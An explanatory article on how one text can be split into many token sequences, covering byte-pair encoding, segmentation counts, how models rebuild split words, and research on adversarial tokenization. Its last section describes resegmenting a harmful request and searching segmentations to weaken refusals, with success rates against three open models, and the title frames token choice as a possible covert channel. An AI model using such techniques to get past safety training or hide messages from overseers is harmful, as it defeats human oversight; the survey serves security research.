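# Alternative tokenizations of the same text as a covert channel and an attack surface

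## How one text can have many token sequences

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. Each token has a number, its token ID, and the model works only with these numbers. A separate program, the tokenizer, encodes text into a sequence of token IDs before the model runs and decodes the IDs the model produces into text.

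The same text can usually be split into tokens in several ways, though each token sequence decodes to only one text because the tokenizer just looks up each ID and joins the pieces. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models splits into [p, enguin]. Its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", so [peng, uin] spells the same word. A tokenizer normally returns one fixed sequence for each text, and developers normally train models on that sequence alone. Models still accept the other sequences as input and can also write them. Researchers have therefore asked whether someone could use these sequences to manipulate a model, and whether a model could hide something in them that nobody reading the text would notice.

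### Byte-pair encoding

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data and which Rico Sennrich and colleagues adapted for machine translation in 2016. It starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. (A byte is a unit of computer storage; a plain English letter takes one, an emoji usually four or more.)

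Suppose the whole training text consists of the word "the" five times, "then" three times, and "moth", "pen" and "men" once each, and that pairs never run from one word into the next. The vocabulary starts with the seven letters that occur: t, h, e, n, m, o and p. Four rounds of merging go like this:

| Round | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | t + h | 9 | th |
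| 2 | th + e | 8 | the |
| 3 | the + n | 3 | then |
| 4 | e + n | 2 | en |

The tokenizer keeps an ordered list of merges. To encode a new text, it splits the text into letters and applies the merges in that order, so "then" goes from [t, h, e, n] to [th, e, n], to [the, n], and finally to the single token [then].

Each merge shortens the training text but removes nothing from the vocabulary. *Task-Centric Acceleration of Small-Language Models* (2026) formally defines the final vocabulary as the starting symbols plus every token that a merge created, which here makes eleven entries. The tokenizer needs the shorter tokens. Without "th" it could not encode "moth" in three tokens, and without the single letters it could not encode a new word such as "hope" at all. But the shorter tokens also make other spellings of "then" possible. The sequence [th, en] decodes to "then" just as [then] does,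 although the tokenizer will never produce it, because the merges for "th" and "the" use up the letter e before the merge for "en" can apply.

Real vocabularies are much larger. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) gives about 50,000 tokens for OpenAI's early model GPT-2, 128,000 for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3. According to the same paper, most current open models use either BPE that starts from the 256 possible byte values or a tokenizer that falls back to single bytes when no other token fits. Either way, every text has at least one encoding, and nearly every text has many.

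### Canonical and non-canonical segmentations

Any sequence of tokens that decodes to a given text is a segmentation of that text. The canonical segmentation is the one that the tokenizer returns, and all the others are non-canonical. Resegmentation means giving a text a different segmentation on purpose, without changing a character. (Many papers call the sequence itself a "tokenization" and the change "retokenization".)

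We can check whether a token sequence is canonical by decoding it to text, encoding that text again, and comparing the result with the original tokens. The tokens match only if the sequence was canonical, whereas encoding text and then decoding it always returns the original text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives short examples from GPT-2's tokenizer. The IDs 83 and 258 stand for "t" and "he", and the IDs 400 and 68 stand for "th" and "e". Both pairs decode to "the", which the tokenizer encodes as the single ID 1169, so neither pair is canonical.

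The canonical tokenization of a string is not necessarily the shortest, or the one a linguist would find most sensible. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thinging" into three tokens, [T, hing, ing], even though its vocabulary contains "Th" and "inging", which together spell the same string. This happens because BPE applies its merges in a fixed order and does not search for a shorter sequence.

### Counting the segmentations

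Listing every segmentation of a long text is hopeless, but counting them is easy. Number the positions between characters from 0, before the first letter, to n, after the last. Let W(j) be the number of ways to cut the text up to position j into tokens. There is one way to cut nothing, so W(0) = 1. After that:

W(j) = the sum of W(i) over every earlier position i for which the text from i to j is a token.

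The rule works because every segmentation that reaches j has exactly one last token, and that token starts at some position i. With the eleven-token vocabulary above, the count for "then" runs as follows:

| Position | Tokens that end there | Ways to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "t" from 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "h" from 1, "th" from 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 3 | "e" from 2, "the" from 0 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 4 | "n" from 3, "en" from 2, "then" from 0 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |

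The six are [then], [the, n], [th, en], [th, e, n], [t, h, en] and [t, h, e, n].

A four-letter word such as "then" has three gaps between letters, and each gap is either cut or not, so it would have 2³ = 8 segmentations if every stretch of letters were a token. This vocabulary lacks "he" and "hen", which rules out two of the eight and leaves six. A text of n characters has at most 2^(n−1) segmentations. Actual counts are lower because most long stretches of text are not tokens. They still grow exponentially, since choices in different parts of a text multiply. For example, a 40-letter string made of ten copies of "then" has at least 6¹⁰ segmentations, about 60 million.

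*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts 52 segmentations of the word "Tokens" for the Llama 2 tokenizer. Six letters allow only 32, but this tokenizer presumably puts a space marker in front of the word, which adds a seventh character. For the paper's one-paragraph abstract, the count exceeds 10²⁶⁷.

A diagram can represent every segmentation of a text. Each node is a position in the text, each arrow is a token that leads from one position to a later one, and each path from start to end is one segmentation. The time needed to count the paths grows only in proportion to the number of arrows. Experimenters can also use the diagram to pick a segmentation at random, with equal chances for all, by choosing each arrow with probability proportional to the number of ways to finish from the position it leads to. *Language Models are not Equally Robust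 to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses this method to produce test inputs.

### Two measures of distance

Experimenters also measure how far a segmentation lies from the canonical one. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh and colleagues define this distance as the minimum number of tokens that must be inserted to turn the canonical sequence into the other one, ignoring deletions. The distance from [then] to [th, en] is 2, because both tokens must be inserted. They ignore deletions because they know of no fast way to sample uniformly from all segmentations at a chosen distance when deletions also count, and they suspect that the problem is intractable.

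Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, use depth, the number of tokens in the sequence minus the number in the canonical one. Splitting [then] into [th, en] gives a depth of 1. In their example, the request "Hotwire a car" has four canonical tokens, which they split into seven, [H, ot, w, ire, a, c, ar] (spaces omitted). Three of the canonical tokens each split in two, which gives a depth of 3 and an edit distance of 6.

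If a segmentation only breaks canonical tokens into smaller pieces, its edit distance equals its depth plus the number of canonical tokens it breaks. A distance of 10 is therefore a milder change than a depth of 10, and curves from papers that use different measures aren't directly comparable without conversion. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, add a third scale, the number of splits per canonical token, which for such segmentations is the depth divided by the length of the canonical sequence.

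Depth does not capture a change in where the text is cut if the number of tokens stays the same. In their 2024 paper, Geh and colleagues discuss the string "Hypnopaturist", whose canonical segmentation is [Hyp, nop, atu, rist]. The alternative [Hyp, no, patu, rist] also has four tokens, so its depth is 0, but its edit distance is 2. Depth can even be negative. With GPT-2's tokenizer, "Thinging" can be segmented as [Th, inging], which is one token shorter than the canonical form.

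Segmentations are spread unevenly over these scales. For the word "tokenization" under Llama 3, most lie near the middle of the range of edit distances, and few lie close to the canonical one. An experimenter who samples uniformly from all segmentations will therefore mostly test heavily fragmented text. To study small changes, the experimenter has to fix the distance first and sample only from segmentations at that distance. Geh and colleagues extended the diagram to do this.

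### The probability of a text

A language model gives a probability to a token sequence, by multiplying the probability of the first token, of the second token given the first, and so on. Several sequences spell the same text, so the probability of the text is the sum over all its segmentations:

P(text) = Σ P(t), over every token sequence t that decodes to the text.

For "then" in the toy vocabulary the sum has six terms. It begins P(then) + P(the) × P(n | the) + P(th) × P(en | th), where the bar means "given", and three more terms follow for the remaining segmentations. (Each term also needs a factor for the chance that the text stops there.)

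In everyday use, people skip the sum and treat the probability of the canonical sequence as the probability of the text. Vieira and colleagues point out that these values are not quite probabilities, because they add up to less than 1 across all possible texts. A standard model's last step gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so every non-canonical sequence also has a nonzero probability.

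The shortcut that made counting fast doesn't work for computing the sum exactly with a full language model. The counting rule could combine all the ways to reach position 3 into one number because how a path got there didn't affect what followed. In a language model, the probability of the next token depends on the whole sequence of earlier tokens. The text is the same after [th, e] and [t, h, e], but the model may give "n" a different probability, so the two paths cannot share an entry in the table. In a much simpler model, where each token depends only on the one before it, one entry for each position and last token is enough to make the sum easy to compute.

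Papers differ in how they describe the difficulty of computing the sum. *Adversarial Tokenization*, by Geh and colleagues, calls it "NP-hard", while Wolf and colleagues call it "#P-hard in general". The original theorem, in the 2024 paper by Geh and colleagues, is that computing the sum is #P-hard. That paper also proves that deciding whether any single segmentation has a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete. NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions there are. Anyone who can count the solutions also knows whether there are any, so the sum is also NP-hard, but this is a weaker statement than #P-hard.

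The proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a text. The puzzle has a set of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Geh and colleagues write "abc" once for every variable and then "d" once for every condition, and they allow only the tokens a, bc, ab, c and d. Each "abc" then has exactly two segmentations, [a, bc] for true and [ab, c] for false, so each segmentation of the whole text assigns a truth value to every variable. Their model gives each "d" a probability close to 1 if the earlier tokens satisfy its condition and a tiny probability otherwise. Every assignment that solves the puzzle adds nearly the same amount to the sum and every other assignment adds almost nothing, so the number of solutions can be calculated from the sum. Counting 3-SAT solutions is a standard example of a #P-hard problem.

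This is a worst-case result. It assumes a class of models broad enough to include any next-token probabilities the proof needs, and it does not show that the sum is infeasible to compute for a particular trained model and an ordinary sentence. For ordinary text, the canonical tokenization usually accounts for most of the sum. Geh and colleagues estimated the sum by sampling segmentations for three small models, Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Mamba 130M, and the estimate was never meaningfully higher than the canonical probability. They could compare the estimate with the exact sum only for short strings. Nobody can compute the exact sum for longer strings, where a sampler could in principle miss a likely segmentation.

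In exceptional cases, a model gives an alternative tokenization more probability than the canonical one. For the text "tongueless", Gemma gives [tongue, less] a probability of about 52% and the canonical tokenization, which has three tokens, about 47%. For "Hypnopaturist", the alternative [Hyp, no, patu, rist] gets more than 99% of the probability and the canonical tokenization gets 0.04%.

### Same bytes, different tokens

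Some other well-known tricks look similar to alternative tokenization but change the text itself. A Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a" on most screens, but a computer stores it as different bytes. A zero-width space is invisible but adds three bytes. A misspelling such as "teh" changes the order of the letters. A byte-by-byte comparison with the original text will find any of these changes. The tokenizer encodes the altered text in its usual way, so the model receives the canonical tokens of an unusual text.

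Resegmentation gives the model an unusual token sequence for the same text, so a byte-by-byte comparison shows no difference and a filter for odd characters has nothing to remove. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, value it as a research tool because the text stays the same. A paraphrase or a typo may change a model's answer because it changes the wording, but wording cannot be the cause when a new segmentation changes the answer. The unchanged text also limits the use of resegmentation outside the laboratory, because the segmentation is lost unless some part of the system keeps the token IDs, for example when a program saves only the plain text.

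Two token sequences can differ even when they split the text in the same places, because some vocabularies contain the same string twice. In Gemma 2, the IDs 330 and 235317 both decode to the letter "q", probably because one is the ordinary letter and the other is the fallback entry for the byte that encodes it. Swapping one for the other gives a new sequence with a depth of 0 and an edit distance of 1. The counting rule therefore has to add W(i) once for each matching ID.

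In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh and colleagues count 8,381 pairs of tokens that map to the same string in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) and 309,862 in Llama 3. The Llama 3 count can exceed the model's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens because m tokens with the same decoded string make m(m−1)/2 pairs. A single group of about 790 tokens would account for nearly all of the Llama 3 pairs. A likely candidate for such a group is the set of tokens that hold only part of a multi-byte character. Such a fragment is not valid text on its own, but common software libraries suppress the resulting error, as Vieira and colleagues note. Many different fragments can then decode to the same replacement symbol. Unlike the two versions of "q", these fragments are not interchangeable, because they complete different characters inside a full sequence.

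So anyone who controls the token IDs can choose among a vast number of sequences without changing the visible text. Whoever prepares the input might use this choice to affect the model that reads it. A model could also use it while writing, one token at a time, to convey information or to work something out for itself.

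## How models read segmentations they were not trained on

Models handle non-canonical text much better than their training would suggest. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three open models the same questions tokenized in three ways: canonically, with a random segmentation, and with one token per character. The random segmentations only split canonical tokens into smaller pieces, so all the original boundaries stayed in place. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and were instruction-tuned, which means they were trained on pairs of instructions and responses after the initial training on raw text.

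### Accuracy on resegmented questions

The table shows results on 500 questions that Zheng and colleagues sampled from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. The last two columns give the share of its canonical score that each model kept, averaged over all 20 benchmarks in the study.

| Model | MMLU score, canonical | Change, random | Change, characters | Share kept, random | Share kept, characters |
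| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71.7 | −3.7 | −7.3 | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | −11.6 | −24.0 | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.5 | −16.3 | −29.1 | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The averages somewhat overstate how well the models read unfamiliar segmentations, because a model that guesses among four options still scores about 25%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, OLMo-2's score fell from 85.4% with canonical tokens to 36.4% with single characters. It kept 43% of its score, but only about a fifth of its lead over guessing.

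The losses also depend on the task. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, Qwen-2.5 lost 0.8 points with random segmentations and nothing with single characters. On Winograd, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, it lost 16.8 points with random segmentations and 26.6 with single characters, more than OLMo-2 did. All three models kept slightly more of their score when they wrote out an answer than when they only picked an option. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model writing a longer answer soon has its own canonical text to continue from.

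Accuracy falls further as the segmentation gets finer. Zheng and colleagues varied the fineness with BPE-dropout, which skips each merge with a set probability, and found that scores generally dropped as the token sequence grew longer relative to the canonical one. Geh and colleagues saw the same trend in a much smaller test. They wrote 15 questions with four possible answers each and sampled 128 segmentations at every edit distance from the canonical one. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right option, in canonical tokens, a higher probability than the three wrong ones. For Llama 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 7B, average accuracy declined smoothly with distance, with no sharp drop near the canonical segmentation. These are averages, and single segmentations at the same distance can still differ a lot in accuracy.

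Most of this evidence is in English. Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen-2.5-7B on two Chinese benchmarks, where splitting the text into single characters lowered its scores by 3.6 points on general knowledge and 2.0 on mathematics. Chinese words usually have only one or two characters, so splitting them is a milder change than spelling out an English word. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) studied resegmentation across languages and, according to Wolf and colleagues, found that models are more robust in some languages than in others.

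### Tasks where another segmentation helps

A canonical token hides its letters or digits from the model, so a finer or better-aligned segmentation might help with tasks that depend on them. Zheng and colleagues built four such tasks and tested Llama-3.1-8B on them.

| Task | Alternative segmentation | Canonical score | Alternative score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting a letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5 | 73.5 |
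| Finding words to fit an acronym | Single characters | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | Single characters | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Adding or subtracting ten-digit numbers | Groups of three digits from the right | 36.5 | 70.2 |

The arithmetic result has the clearest explanation. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so it cuts 8492079913 into [849, 207, 991, 3]. Grouping from the right gives [8, 492, 079, 913], which separates the thousands and millions as commas do.

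The gains from single characters are harder to generalize. Zheng and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected spelling to matter. But on CUTE, an existing benchmark of letter and word manipulation, the same Llama model lost 15.3 points when its input was split into single characters. So we can't assume that character-level segmentation helps, even on spelling tasks.

### Rebuilding words from fragments

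Detokenization is the leading explanation for how a model can read combinations of tokens it has never seen. In its early layers, the model merges the fragments of a word into a representation close to the one it would have had for the whole word.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token position and updates these states in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position separately. Information about earlier fragments of a word can reach a position only through attention, so the last fragment is the first position where the model can combine information from the whole word.

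In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2 7B rebuilds a split word at the position of its last piece. They took words that the model normally reads as one token and split them at random into two to five pieces. They then compared the last piece's hidden state with the input vectors of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Around layer 15 of 32, the nearest token was the original word more than 80% of the time.

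This shows that the hidden states contain the word, but not that the model uses it. To test that, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the few feed-forward updates at the last piece that pointed to the whole word. The share of words they could find in the hidden states fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates had little or no effect.

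They then split the names of countries and asked the model for the capitals. It answered 88% correctly without deletions, 74% after random deletions, and 41% after they deleted the updates that pointed to the country's name. Random deletions did some damage, but most of the larger drop was specific to the rebuilt word.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied the more extreme case of single characters in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. In one experiment, they removed the whole word that the model rebuilds from its characters. From a chosen layer onward, they subtracted the part of the characters' hidden states that pointed toward that word. Accuracy on four question sets fell substantially when the removal started in the early layers but hardly changed when it started in the late ones,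 which suggests that the model had already used the word by then.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues stopped the characters of each word from attending to one another in the first five layers, and the models rebuilt fewer words. They also gave one model the question "What is the capital of France?" letter by letter and blocked attention only among the letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 99.98% to 18%. The next most likely answers were Rome, Berlin and Madrid, so the model still answered with capitals but no longer reliably identified the country.

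Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out what attention and the feed-forward step each contribute to rebuilding a split word. They compared pairs of split words where the model rebuilds one well and the other badly. For example, Llama 2 7B rebuilds "poor" well from [po, or] but rebuilds "error" badly from [err, or]. The last piece is the same in both, so the difference must come from what attention brings in from the piece before it. When they copied the attention output of a single early layer from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the model's later hidden state moved toward "poor". Over thousands of such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the two runs.

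Busigin and Pinter also tested pairs with the same first piece, such as [fo, lder] and [fo, od]. Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore supplies the earlier piece, and the feed-forward step combines it with the last one. They found the same pattern in all twelve models they tested, always within roughly the first third of the layers.

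Kaplan and colleagues think the feed-forward step retrieves words from an "inner lexicon". Busigin and Pinter argue against a lookup of separate entries, because the rebuilt word changed gradually as they scaled the feed-forward output up and down, instead of appearing suddenly at a threshold. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Kaplan and colleagues already call their lexicon "soft" and allow several vectors to combine into one word.

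More importantly, the account doesn't yet explain why some models cope so much better than others. On ARC-Easy, Yang and colleagues could recover at most 54% of the canonical tokens from the hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B and 70% from those of Llama 3.2 3B. Yet splitting the text into single characters lowered Qwen's accuracy by 2.3 points and Llama's by 35.8.

When a model recovers words may matter more than how many it recovers in total. Llama recovers only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers. Within a family, larger models recover more words early and lose less accuracy. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5 1.5B loses 24.5 points, the 3B model loses 6.7, and the 7B model loses 2.3. But Mistral 7B, which recovers words much as Qwen2.5 7B does, loses 58.4 points, and Yang and colleagues found no single design feature that accounts for such differences between families.

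### Split words and misspelled words

Zheng and colleagues propose that a model treats a split word much like a misspelled one, recognizing the intended word but also detecting that it is written incorrectly. They tested this on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and on the base version, which was only pretrained on raw text.

First, each model received a correctly spelled word split into single characters and was asked to repeat it, correcting any typos. The base model got 90.8% right and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%, so both could identify the word. Each model then received a correctly spelled word split the same way, alongside a misspelling of it in canonical tokens, and was asked which of the two contained the error. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

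Zheng and colleagues describe both scores as random. With 500 words sampled, 55.8% is probably a little better than chance, but still very poor for models that can name the word. In this test, the models could hardly tell a split word from a misspelled one. This could mean that both look misspelled to the models, or that the models can't judge the spelling of split words at all.

The proposal would also explain why base and instruction-tuned models respond differently. When a question is split into single characters, base models produce garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear", though it is often still relevant to the question. A base model's task is to continue a text in the same style, so it would produce errors if the text seemed full of them. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently no matter how the user writes.

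To find out which part of instruction tuning makes the difference, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 1B base model in several ways and measured the share of words in its answers that were common English words. The share was 79% with the usual chat format, which marks where the user's turn ends and the response begins, and 7% without any markers. It was 18% when they kept the markers but replaced each instruction with the opening of its response, so that the model again learned to continue a text. The model needs both a separate speaker and a clear signal of where that speaker's turn ends.

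Other experiments suggest that models process split and misspelled words in similar but not identical ways. When Kaplan and colleagues introduced typos into words, Llama 2 7B matched about 40% of them to the correct word at its best layer, half the rate for split words. In OLMo-2-7B, Jain and colleagues found that typos and resegmentation displace the hidden states in a similar pattern across layers and over training. But on programming tasks, prompts with typos led to more correct solutions than resegmented prompts did with the same number of attempts.

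### Differences that remain

Jain and colleagues say a model has segmentation symmetry if every segmentation of a prompt leads to the same hidden states and output. They found that OLMo-2-7B learns this symmetry only partly. They resegmented programming problems at random and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. During pretraining (the initial training on raw text), the average displacement from the canonical hidden state became much smaller in most layers but never disappeared.

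The average displacement grew in the final layer. Jain and colleagues note that this layer, as they count it, differs from the previous one only by a normalization, which rescales the numbers. The growth might come from the rescaling rather than from further processing of the text.

The remaining differences are large enough to change answers. Jain and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B several random segmentations of each problem and always took the most likely next token, so any variation in its answers came from the segmentation. The more segmentations they tried, the more mathematics and programming problems the model solved at least once. It solved some programming tasks only when the prompt was non-canonical. However, the usual method of sampling several answers to the canonical prompt solved more programming problems with the same number of attempts.

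Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, make the stronger claim that models can mistake a change of tokens for a change of word. They bracketed some words in news articles and asked open models from four families, with 270 million to 30 billion parameters, to replace those words and leave the rest alone. In some of the more than 11,000 trials, the model wrote the same word again but with different tokens, which they call a "phantom edit".

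Most of these cases are not strictly resegmentations. For Gemma 3 4B, 72.2% of phantom edits replaced one token with another single token. The paper attributes these mainly to pairs such as "February" with and without a leading space, which decode to different strings and match only if the comparison ignores the space. Another 19.7% used more tokens than the input did, and this group includes real resegmentations, such as "unbelievable" written as [un, bel, ievable].

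The brackets may also have caused some of the swaps. A word directly after an opening bracket has no leading space, but the same word in running text usually does. A model that dropped the brackets but failed to replace the word would write the version with the space, which could look like a phantom edit.

Ayoobi and colleagues also blocked the token IDs that had produced phantom edits, and most models then replaced more words. They conclude that the models could already do the task and that the alternative tokens had interfered. But blocking tokens that spell the old word makes it harder for a model to write that word for any reason, so we would expect more replacements even if the model had never confused the two encodings. The experiment shows that models sometimes copy a word in different tokens when they should replace it, but it doesn't establish why.

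### The effect of a single split

Benchmark averages don't show which splits matter, so Wolf and colleagues tested the smallest possible change, replacing one canonical token with two. They wrote 20 short sentences for the test and tried all 526 such splits that the vocabulary allowed. After each split, they measured how well the base version of OLMo-2-7B predicted a fixed continuation of the text.

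The measure is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the continuation, in nats. A higher value means a worse prediction, and each additional nat divides the probability by e, or about 2.72.

The median change in loss was +0.11 nats, which lowers the probability of the continuation by about 10%. For 39.2% of the splits, the model predicted the continuation better than with canonical tokens. The largest increase was 4.02 nats, from splitting "river" into [riv, er] in "The river had carved a deep canyon over", which made the continuation about 56 times less likely. Among the splits that raised the loss, the worst tenth accounted for a third of the total increase.

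Busigin and Pinter's work suggests that a single split can do so much damage because the model may treat the last piece of a word as the start of a new one. When they split "advanced" as [ad, vanced], Llama 2 7B predicts sensible continuations such as "technology". When they split it as [advance, d], which looks more natural to a human reader, the likely next tokens include "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

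To measure how often this matters, they also ranked split words by how closely the model's hidden state matched the one for the whole word. The model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the unsplit word 78% of the time in the closest-matching fifth and 24% of the time in the least closely matching fifth.

Simple properties of a split predict little of its effect on loss. Wolf and colleagues tried seven, including how common the token and its pieces are, how long the token is, and where the cut falls. The sentence a split came from explained 17.9% of the variance in the change in loss, and adding all seven properties raised this only to 21.0%.

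The model's own early layers are more informative. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads hidden states) on an early layer of Llama 2 7B to tell well-rebuilt words from badly rebuilt ones. Given one word of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly 94% of the time when the words stood alone and 97% when they appeared in ordinary sentences. The task was easier because they left out the middle 60% of words.

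The same number of splits can also affect one text mildly and another severely. Wolf and colleagues took 16 of the sentences and split one token after another at random, up to a depth of 20 splits, with 50 sequences per sentence. The average loss rose with depth in every sentence. In nine sentences each further split tended to do more damage than the last, in four it did less, and in three there was no clear trend. Of the variance in the change in loss, 36% came from a rise with depth that all sentences shared, 43% from differences between sentences, and 21% from which tokens were split.

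A base model's sensitive splits also poorly predict those of the version people use. Wolf and colleagues repeated the single-split measurements on instruction-tuned models from three families and found that most of the sensitive positions had changed. Only about 10% of the base model's pattern remained in Olmo-3, and 30% to 44% in OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 (a model built on Llama 3.1). Most of the change came from the first stage of instruction tuning.

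This unevenness limits what we can conclude about safety from the benchmark results. Zheng and colleagues drew their segmentations at random, and most splits drawn at random have little effect. Someone who can run the model many times can instead search for the few segmentations with a large effect. They can also target something other than accuracy, for example by looking for a segmentation that leaves a harmful request understandable but makes the model less likely to refuse it.

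## How resegmenting a request weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help. This safety training comes after pretraining and, like most training, uses canonical tokens. In adversarial tokenization, an attacker leaves the wording of a harmful request unchanged and chooses a segmentation that gets the model to answer instead of refusing. Geh and colleagues introduced the attack in 2025 and tested it against chat models, against separate safety classifiers, and as a way to hijack someone else's conversation. Most other jailbreaks (attacks on safety training) change the text, for example by adding a string of odd characters or presenting the request as part of a story.

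### What the attacker needs

The attacker must control the token IDs that the model receives. Typing a request into a chat window doesn't give that control, because the service tokenizes the text itself and passes canonical tokens to the model. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing attacks, describes this arrangement as typical of hosted models.

Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can feed it any token IDs, but they can also fine-tune it to stop refusing, so the attack adds little to what they could already do. The attack matters more when one party runs the model and another can send it token IDs.

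Some interfaces accept token IDs as prompts. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create completion* still listed arrays of token IDs as valid prompts in November 2026. The page names only three models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002. OpenAI labelled the interface "legacy" in 2023 and said it had no plans to release new models through it. An unofficial list, *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, gives September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for all three models, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists fine-tuned versions of two of them for retirement in 2026. If OpenAI kept to that date, none of its models now accept this prompt format.

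Other software has copied the format. vLLM, an open-source program for serving open-weight models, describes its completions interface as compatible with OpenAI's. A company that opens such an interface to its customers may therefore let them choose token IDs, perhaps unintentionally.

Geh and colleagues' search also needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Wolf and colleagues point out that an attacker who can send token IDs doesn't need the probabilities, because random segmentations also work fairly often.

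### Finding a segmentation that works

Geh and colleagues first tested random segmentations of a single request, for malware to disrupt a bank, on Llama 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 7B. They sampled 16 segmentations at every edit distance from the canonical sequence and generated 32 responses to each. They scored the responses with StrongREJECT, an automatic evaluator that gives 0 to a refusal and up to 1 to a useful answer.

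The canonical segmentation tended to score lowest. With Llama 3, scores rose with distance from it and then fell, while with OLMo 2 they mostly kept rising. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 gradually loses the meaning of the request and that OLMo 2 retains it better. Model size could explain the difference, since the OLMo model has seven times as many parameters. When Zheng and colleagues compared models of similar size, OLMo 2 lost more accuracy than Llama.

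Random sampling is a slow way to find a segmentation that works, so Geh and colleagues designed a search that improves one step by step. It can be illustrated with the word "then" and the eleven-token vocabulary from the first section. Suppose the current segmentation is [the, n]. Its neighbours are the segmentations that need exactly two inserted tokens, which here are [th, en] and [th, e, n]. For each neighbour, the program asks the model how likely it is to begin its reply in a chosen way. It moves to the neighbour with the highest probability and repeats the process from there. In symbols, the search tries to find

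the segmentation v of the request that maximizes P(r | v),

where r is the chosen opening. For a harmful request, r is the start of a compliant answer. Geh and colleagues expect a segmentation that makes one compliant opening likely to do the same for others with a similar meaning, so the model need not produce that exact wording.

Finding the best segmentation exactly is probably infeasible, for the same reason that computing the exact sum over segmentations is. The attack therefore uses a local search, which can stop at a segmentation that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. To save time, Geh and colleagues checked only a random sample of neighbours at each step, so their results understate what a full search could find. They started from a random segmentation because searches that started from the canonical one ended with worse segmentations.

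This kind of search can target behavior other than refusals. Steger and colleagues used it on multiple-choice questions to look for segmentations that made a wrong answer more likely than the right one.

### Refusals in three small models

In their main test, Geh and colleagues used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, to compare resegmentation with three attacks that change the text. GCG adds an optimized string after the request, AutoDAN adds text on both sides of it, and FFA places the request in a fixed template such as a science-fiction story. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores over 32 responses per request.

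| Model | Canonical | Resegmented | GCG | AutoDAN | FFA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 0.023 | 0.275 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.022 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.429 | 0.109 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 | 0.214 | 0.044 | 0.239 | 0.447 |

Resegmentation raised the score of every model, but it was the strongest attack only on Llama 3. On Gemma 2, AutoDAN scored almost three times as high as resegmentation, and GCG scored slightly higher than resegmentation. On OLMo 2, FFA scored about twice as high as resegmentation.

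An average score of 0.275 could mean that about a quarter of the responses complied fully or that more of them complied in part, so it doesn't show how often the attack succeeded. Geh and colleagues therefore also used GPT-4o mini to rate each response's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and counted only a 5 as a success. By that standard, resegmentation raised the success rate on AdvBench from 1.1% to 23.7% for Llama 3, from 0.6% to 6.1% for Gemma 2, and from 0.3% to 10.8% for OLMo 2.

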